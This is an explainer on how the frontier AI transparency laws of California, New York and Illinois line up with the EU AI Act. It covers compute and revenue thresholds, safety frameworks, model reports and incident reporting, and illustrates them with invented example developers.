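# Aligning US state AI transparency laws with federal and international rules for frontier AI

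## The state, federal and international rules for frontier AI at the end of 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A single model can write software, hold a conversation and analyse scientific data. Only a few companies have the computing power and money to build them. The European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require these companies to assess the most serious risks of their models and disclose how they limit them. The US federal government has no such law. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic must therefore follow several governments' rules for the same model, and the more closely those rules match, the less work it has to repeat.

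The state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (FLOPs), including those used in later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one that its developer trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many different tasks. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and applies its strictest requirements to those with "systemic risk", a class that starts at a lower level of computation.

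### Why governments ask for disclosure

Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information about their systems and outsiders have some means of checking it. They also argued for incident reporting, because even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every harm and some harms only show up once people use a model.

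California's legislators adopted much of this reasoning in the findings that open SB 53, the state's frontier AI law (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They wrote that the leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Outside ratings support their account. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 index compiled by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Only three of the seven firms in that index reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

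All three state laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

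CSIS compared nine texts on frontier AI and found four duties in every one: writing a safety framework, which is a standing document on how the developer handles severe risks; publishing it, usually with some redactions; assessing each model for dangerous capabilities; and taking measures to reduce the risks found. The state laws also give the framework legal force, so the developer writes much of the rule it must follow. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to comply with its published framework, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not.

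### The laws, their dates and their enforcers

| | Applies from | Receives reports | Seeks or imposes penalties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
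| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | AI Office | European Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

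Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The New York State Senate's codified text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives a start date of January 1, 2027. The Department of Financial Services can make its own rules, including further reporting or publication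 requirements, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York's duties could therefore diverge from California's without a new vote in the legislature.

Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI transparency law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is the first of these laws to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the state disclosure statement and whistleblower protections start in January 2027, and the safety framework and audits in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later start date for incident reporting, so it also applies from January 2027.

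The EU's 2024 AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act describes these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, gives the details. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. For models already on the market before then, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

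Enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) dates the AI Office's powers to August 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that the office "can now enforce" the rules. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained during the negotiations, the delay did not directly affect the office's powers over model providers. Besides imposing fines, the office can demand information, examine a model, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market.

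The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice. But on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. By mid-October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described incidents at AI labs as a test of the new regime. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

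No federal statute governs frontier AI in the United States. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and none of the frontier AI bills introduced since has become law. President Trump's administration has opposed state regulation, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. The administration grew more concerned about safety in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. But the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release, and the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September is also voluntary. Pritzker presented SB 315 as a response to the lack of binding federal rules. Before signing it, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing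 similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

### How the texts came to resemble each other

The state laws took their compute threshold from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, which used 10^26 operations to identify the most powerful models. CSIS describes that figure as the reference point for most state bills and a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act, who were drafting their own chapter on these models at about the same time.

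California's first attempt to legislate, SB 1047, used the threshold but was much more demanding. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and the operators of large computing clusters. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it looked only at the largest and most expensive models. He then asked three senior academics and policy experts for advice, and their working group delivered the final California report in June 2025.

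Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, around that report within weeks, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53's findings repeat word for word the report's principle on building "a robust and transparent evidence environment". The report also favoured outside evaluation of models. In July 2025 the bill gained a requirement to retain an outside evaluator, but the final text omits it. The law also kept the compute threshold despite the governor's objection to SB 1047, though according to its findings, smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

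New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original bill would have barred developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that removed the deployment ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and took most of the remaining text from California's law, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect",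 in which other states follow California's rules.

Illinois then drew on California's and New York's laws. Its definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are nearly identical to California's, and its 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement follow New York's. Its annual audit requirement goes beyond both laws.

Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all of them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says only that the requirements could become one. Davis Wright Tremaine's conclusion holds for the core documents but less well for audits, filings and deadlines, where a developer that complied only with California's law would fall short in Illinois.

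### Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on what

CSIS's comparison covers six state bills and laws, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a legislative proposal by Anthropic. It mainly finds that these texts agree on how to govern a model but differ on what to govern. The agreement is strongest on the four shared duties. Beyond those, for example, RAISE has no whistleblower protections, and only some of the texts require a developer to use outside evaluators.

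The rules differ in who has duties, how large a model must be, which risks count and how much harm makes a catastrophe. The EU's rules are the broadest on the last three. They cover smaller models, and they add societal risks such as large-scale manipulation to the risks covered by the state laws, which are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment, with no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore have to report an incident to the EU but not to California.

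To explain why governments with such different politics settled on the same methods, CSIS points to the people involved, and it doubts that Europe exported its model. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write the California report while serving as vice chair of another of the code's working groups. Many of the same civil society groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did the same few companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

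This explains the similarity between European and American rules well. The states' rules are similar for the simpler reason that New York and Illinois copied California's SB 53, which had already survived industry opposition. CSIS also allows for this, suggesting that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. Either way, the common core is what governments and companies could both accept, and CSIS calls it a minimum.

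The CSIS comparison ends in June 2026, and a compliance team should verify its details. It lists a 15-day deadline for ordinary incident reports in Illinois, but the enacted law sets 72 hours. At one point it also dates SB 53 to January 2027 instead of January 2026.

### How two rules can relate, and how governments can bring them together

For someone who has to comply, a general resemblance between two laws matters less than how particular duties relate.

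Two laws impose the same duty when one act satisfies both. For example, California and New York require the transparency report that accompanies a new model to include the same basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A developer can meet both requirements with a single page on its website.

A duplicate duty requires a developer to submit the same content again, separately. All three states require a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models. The developer can write the summary once but must send it to three agencies.

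A developer that meets the stricter of two rules also meets the other. For example, a developer that has its incident report ready within New York's 72-hour deadline can also meet California's 15-day deadline.

Two rules truly conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. For example, a federal contract might forbid a developer to disclose a risk assessment that California's SB 53 requires it to summarise in public. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. None of the three state laws forbids what another requires. The practical burden comes mostly from duplicate and stricter duties.

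Governments can reduce that burden in three ways. The first is to write similar laws, as New York and Illinois did. Developers then have the same duty in each state, but each state still has its own agency and its own filings. Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to work toward harmonising their laws to hold down the cost of compliance.

Recognition removes duplication by letting compliance with one government's rule count as compliance with another's. All three state laws provide for it in some form, but only for federal rules. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and a developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead. A report to New York or the EU does not satisfy California's requirement.

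Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, goes furthest because it can remove a state duty without a federal duty replacing it. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The act similarly overrides any rule that California cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

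## Working out which rules apply to a developer and a model

Which rules apply to a developer depends on how much computation went into each model, how much revenue its corporate group had last year, and where and in what form it makes the model available. In the three states, computation determines whether the law applies, and revenue determines how heavy the duties are. In the EU, the applicable rules depend mostly on computation, and revenue affects only the size of a possible fine.

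### The state test: computation

The threshold of 10^26 operations applies to a model's whole training history. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or "other material modifications" by the developer. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 passes the threshold, even though neither stage does alone. New York and Illinois use the same rule in almost the same words.

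The count includes the original training run, so a lightly tuned update of a frontier model is also a frontier model. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is harder to classify. New York's original RAISE bill defined "knowledge distillation", but the amended law does not mention it. None of the three laws settles whether the larger model's computation counts towards the smaller one's total.

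A company can become a frontier developer on the day it starts a large training run. California and New York apply the term to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the limit. A company's status therefore depends partly on its plans.

Under the same wording, a firm that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with a little computing power does not become a frontier developer, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's text has a shorter definition that omits the phrase about what the person has used or intends to use. The same reading is still the natural one there, but the text supports it less clearly.

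### The state test: revenue

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its owner. The laws do not limit the figure to revenue from AI, so a small laboratory inside a large retail group would count as large. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer whose revenue passes $500 million during 2027 takes on the heavier duties in January 2028.

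Every frontier developer has some duties, whatever its revenue. It must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also prohibit it from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers.

Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report and send the states summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York and Illinois require them to file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts, and to pay a share of the agency's costs. Illinois also requires an annual audit from 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later.

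Some legal summaries do not clearly distinguish large frontier developers from other frontier developers. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois bill as applying to "large frontier developers". A start-up that relied on that description would miss its duty to report incidents within 72 hours. A California State Assembly committee was more precise about SB 53, noting that developers who reach only the compute threshold must still publish a high-level transparency report.

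The states can seek their main civil penalties only from large frontier developers. The law firm Davis Polk notes this limit for New York, and the penalty sections in California and Illinois have the same one. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face the $1 million penalty. It still faces some legal risk, since an employee in California can sue over retaliation.

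### The EU test

The EU has two compute thresholds and no revenue threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, and a model above that compute level that does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the rules.

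Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, which subjects its provider to the Act's stricter duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument.

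The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can also designate a model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the factors listed in the Act, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. None of the state laws gives an agency a comparable power over individual models.

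The EU also counts computation slightly differently from the states. The AI Act's recitals include computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model produces, while the state laws do not mention it. A developer that relies heavily on synthetic data could have a higher total under the AI Act than under California's law, and it needs records that support both totals. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies an existing model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

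### Location, internal use and open weights

New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). This barely limits its reach over models offered on a public website. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the California, Illinois and New York laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, and so to any major frontier developer in the world. Of the three states, only New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research.

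Duties under the EU AI Act apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider can do this by selling access through an interface or by building the model into a product it offers there. According to the Act's recitals, the duties do not apply to a model that the provider uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

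The state duties start earlier than the EU ones. A large frontier developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, and any frontier developer must report an incident even if the model never left the company. Only the transparency report requirement begins at deployment, which the state laws define as making a model available to a third party. Giving a model to outside testers for evaluation does not count. A developer that keeps a very large model for its own research may therefore have state duties and no EU ones.

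The state laws do not exempt developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Their definition of deployment expressly includes making a model available for modification and copying. The EU exempts providers of genuinely open models from some of the documentation duties, but still requires them to have a copyright policy. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so it is of little use to frontier developers.

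### Three invented developers

Alder, Birch and Cedar each have one model, which they offer to customers in all three states and the EU. Alder's model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the company has $2 billion in revenue. Birch's model also took more than 10^26 operations, but the company has only $100 million in revenue and no affiliates. Cedar's model took 4 × 10^25 operations, and the company has $5 billion in revenue. The table shows their duties once all three state laws are fully in force.

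| | Alder (above 10^26, $2 billion) | Birch (above 10^26, $100 million) | Cedar (4 × 10^25, $5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in the states | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Outside the laws |
| Basic transparency report | All three states | All three states | None |
| Incident reports | All three states | All three states | None |
| Whistleblower protections | California, Illinois | California, Illinois | None |
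| Safety framework | All three states (Illinois from 2028) | None | None |
| Summaries of risk assessments | All three states | None | None |
| Disclosure statement and share of costs | New York, Illinois | None | None |
| Independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | None | None |
| Main state civil penalties | Yes | No | No |
| EU duties for all general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

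Birch has light duties in the states and the full set in the EU, where its small revenue does not exempt it. Its maximum EU fine is the fixed €15 million, because 3 percent of its turnover would be only $3 million. Although Cedar is the richest of the three, it has no state duties, but it could be fined up to $150 million in the EU.

Cedar would become a frontier developer if it gave its existing model more than 6 × 10^25 further operations of reinforcement learning, because the total would pass 10^26. It would also become one as soon as it started a new run intended to pass that limit. In either case, its revenue would immediately make it a large frontier developer. California's law has no grace period for writing the framework, so Cedar should have it ready before the run begins.

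### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the state threshold

Cedar's case has a real parallel. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities and that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Anthropic uses.

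Anthropic's figure would match the statutory one only if it covers every stage of training. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after the initial run. If this second-hand report is right, the two figures agree where they were most likely to differ. They could still differ if Anthropic built one model by continuing to train another. The statutory total would then include the earlier model's computation, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's does.

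Even if the counts match, the state laws still apply to Anthropic. Its statement covers only "most" of its models, and a single model above the limit makes a company a frontier developer. A commenter replying to backslashN guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above it. But most of the duties apply to particular models. The safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports have to cover only frontier models. For a Claude model below the 10^26 limit, a system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing and risks) is voluntary under state law, however capable the model is.

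The gap is most serious for incident reporting. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models but do not require it. California's whistleblower provisions are broader, protecting employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risk from any foundation model, with no compute threshold.

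If the leading models of several companies settled between 10^25 and 10^26 operations of training compute, only the EU would have binding rules for them. The state laws would remain in force but apply to few of the models that people use. A developer that trained its model inefficiently could also need a transparency report when the developer of an equally capable model did not.

Estimates for other companies' models suggest that this has not happened across the industry. Our World in Data publishes figures from the research group Epoch AI, and the highest is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than nine times the state threshold. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google.

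### The case for counting computation, and the alternatives

If a rule uses a threshold of training computation, a developer can learn its duties before training begins by estimating the computation from the number of chips and the length of the run. The threshold also doesn't require agreement on what counts as a dangerous ability or how to test for it. Because computation costs money, a high threshold spares most universities and small firms without a list of exemptions.

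A model's training compute is much harder for an outsider to check. Developers usually keep the figure secret, and about half of the models that Epoch AI considers notable have no estimate, many of them the newest leading ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that when a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI estimates the figure from clues such as the hardware used. The commenter on LessWrong had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, but concluded after the disclosure that some of them were probably below 10^26. A state attorney general working from public information could make the same mistake.

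Computation is also a weak test because it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. A fixed threshold can therefore cover models that are no longer at the frontier and miss some that are. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so more and more models cross the threshold. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which will be well behind the frontier by then. But better algorithms also let a company like Anthropic reach the frontier with less computation.

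Legislators have tried or considered several measures besides computation. New York's original RAISE bill used spending. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered developers that spent over $100 million on computing for all their frontier models together, including over $5 million on one model. Invoices are easier to audit than counts of computing operations. But spending has the same flaw as computation, because an efficient developer needs less of both. Spending also changes with the price of chips.

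A capability threshold would target dangerous capabilities directly, for example by covering any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. But the developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained and tested the model, and a company with weak tests could conclude that it was exempt. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which is easier to standardise and measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed it as a basis for voluntary limits on the pace of development. However, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what makes them useful for writing code or solving scientific problems.

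The EU supplements its threshold with designation, which lets a regulator respond to a small but dangerous model. Designation requires a regulator with enough expert staff to notice such a model, and it gives developers less certainty. Still, a low compute threshold backed by designation handles Anthropic's case better than the states' single threshold, because most models never need individual attention and an efficient model isn't exempt just because it is efficient.

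Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals. A lower threshold need not burden small companies much, because the $500 million revenue cutoff would still exempt them from the framework and the audit.

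### How California can change its definitions

California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, and its first deadline is January 1, 2027. The department reports to the legislature, which would have to pass an amendment to change the definitions.

SB 53 requires the department to take into account similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must also align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. No such federal definition is in force, although several bills in Congress contain one. The department has no similar duty to align with international standards. It may not even have to consider the EU's figure of 10^25, because the AI Act is foreign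 legislation and not an international standard in the usual sense. It could still do so under its general duty to assess recent developments.

The department must also consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It should prefer definitions that a developer can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify. Those preferences favour a compute threshold over a capability test, although secrecy around training figures makes compute harder for outsiders to verify. A recommendation to keep the compute threshold but lower it would fit the statute well.

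If the legislature then adopted 10^25, California's threshold would match the EU's, and Cedar would become a large frontier developer under California law. New York and Illinois would still use the 10^26 threshold in their own laws. New York's new office must include any recommended updates in its annual reports from January 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same from January 2029. Until those states made the same change, a developer would have to keep a separate list of covered models for each state.

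## Writing safety frameworks and model reports that satisfy several laws

Alder, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in revenue and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, has to write a standing safety framework and a set of reports for every new model. The state laws and the EU's Code of Practice require much of the same content, but they differ on how detailed it must be, who reads it and how soon the developer must update it.

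### What a safety framework must contain

California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer's framework must cover (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The Illinois General Assembly copied the list almost word for word, and New York's list has the same ten subjects. But New York's amending bill, as posted on the State Senate's site, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them.

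Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* suggests that the difference in verbs between the two laws may not matter in practice. The words "in detail" in New York's law, which her chart omits, matter more. A framework with one sentence on outside testing might satisfy California's law but not New York's, so a developer that wants a single text for both states should write it to New York's standard.

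The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU's equivalent, a "Safety and Security Framework". Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act. The table lists SB 53's ten subjects and shows how the Code compares.

| Subject under SB 53 | EU Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | Missing | No separate item, but the whole framework must be state of the art |
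| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Stricter | Risk tiers with reasons for them, and a forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Mitigations | Stricter | The safety and security measures that each tier would require |
| Review before deployment or extensive internal use | Stricter | Criteria for acceptable risk, which determine whether the developer goes ahead |
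| Assessment by third parties | Stricter | Outside evaluation unless an exception applies, plus any role for governments or other outsiders in decisions |
| Updates to the framework | Stricter | A formal assessment at least every 12 months, and a log of changes |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Stricter | A stated list of attackers that the security must withstand |
| Response to incidents | Stricter | A wider class of incidents, with set steps for tracking them |
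| Internal governance | Stricter | Responsibilities at each level, from the board down |
| Risks from internal use | Same, or missing | Covers models sold in the EU but not a model that the developer keeps purely for itself |

The Code requires more than the state laws do on capability thresholds. Under SB 53, Alder could define a threshold as the point at which a model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and then describe what it does when a model reaches that threshold. The Code also requires Alder to justify its choice of threshold and to estimate when it will have a model beyond its current highest tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

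The Code then requires developers to use the tiers when deciding whether to proceed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, summarises this measure as a rule that developers base "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments before deployment, but a developer could comply without naming any result that would stop a release.

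Security requirements differ in the same way. California requires developers to describe their practices, while the Code requires a "Security Goal" that covers insiders and outside groups. The Code's glossary describes these outside groups as having about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

The Code also requires developers to set points during a model's development, such as a certain amount of training computation, at which they will run quick evaluations. None of the state lists includes this requirement, but California may add something similar. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state to make developers monitor new models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs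 the AI control company AI Squared, said in the article that such rules may be necessary but could also shield OpenAI from smaller competitors. His objection is weaker as long as the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

A developer writing its first framework can start from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template written as if by an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the EU Code, contains placeholders, and may not fully meet the Code. METR, a research organisation, last updated it in August 2025, before California enacted SB 53, so a developer should check it against the ten state subjects, starting with standards and internal use.

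### Which risks the documents must cover

The state laws and the Code also apply these requirements to different risks. The states' threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage applies to a single incident, so a thousand unrelated frauds that cost $2 million each would not meet it.

The laws let a developer disregard risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, from lawful federal government activity, and from combinations of software if its model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

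The Code sets no minimum number of casualties. A developer compiles its own list of systemic risks, drawing on broad types in an appendix, and then adds a fixed set that every signatory must assess. Examples in SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* include risks to fundamental rights, easier development of chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control. The EU's list also includes large-scale manipulation.

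Suppose Alder's model could run thousands of false online identities to sway an election. Alder would have to assess that risk for the EU but could leave it out of its California framework, because the campaign would neither injure anyone nor damage property on the required scale.

The EU's list has limits, at least as its drafters understood it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups argued that a risk is systemic only if it is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. This would exclude a harm that people could cause just as easily with an old model. But the chairs were urging the Commission to adopt this interpretation in its enforcement priorities, so a developer should not assume that the AI Office shares it.

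A risk assessment built on the EU's list will also cover the states' categories, except for models that never reach the EU market. The text should still show which passages deal with catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, which the law defines as protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. If Alder broke a commitment about election manipulation, it could argue that the commitment was never part of its framework under state law. That argument would be much harder to make if the same paragraph also covered cyberattacks.

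### The reports on each model

| Document | Who receives it | When it is due | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| State safety framework | The public | In force in California; January 2027 in New York; January 2028 in Illinois | Annual review; the developer publishes material changes within 30 days |
| EU framework | AI Office, unredacted; a public summary where necessary | Final within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before launch | Assessment every 12 months, or sooner if the framework may be inadequate |
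| State transparency report | The public | By the time of deployment | A substantially modified version of the model |
| EU Model Report | AI Office, unredacted; a public summary where necessary | By the time the model goes on the market | A weakened case for the model's safety; every six months for the most capable models |
| Internal-use summaries | State agencies, confidentially | Every three months by default | Each new reporting period |

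The basic transparency report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. All three states accept this information as part of a system card, so most developers do not need to create a new kind of document.

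Illinois also requires a large developer to provide the summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify its claims more easily. The act does not define "machine-readable". A structured data file with the same wording as the web page would be a cautious way to comply.

Illinois's requirement for transparency reports has no delayed start, so it applies from January 2027, but its framework requirement begins only in 2028. The reports are supposed to summarize assessments made under the framework, so in practice a developer's 2027 Illinois reports will have to refer to the framework it wrote for California and New York.

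The EU Model Report is far more detailed than a state summary. A state summary might report that a test found no dangerous capability, while the Model Report explains how the developer ran and scored the test and, where applicable, how the result compares with human performance. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation so that the AI Office can judge the results independently. The developer also explains in detail why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including its safety margins, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

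Some of the contents are commercially sensitive. A developer must describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. It must also provide the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user writes anything, and report new techniques that change the wider risk landscape, such as an architecture that greatly improves efficiency.

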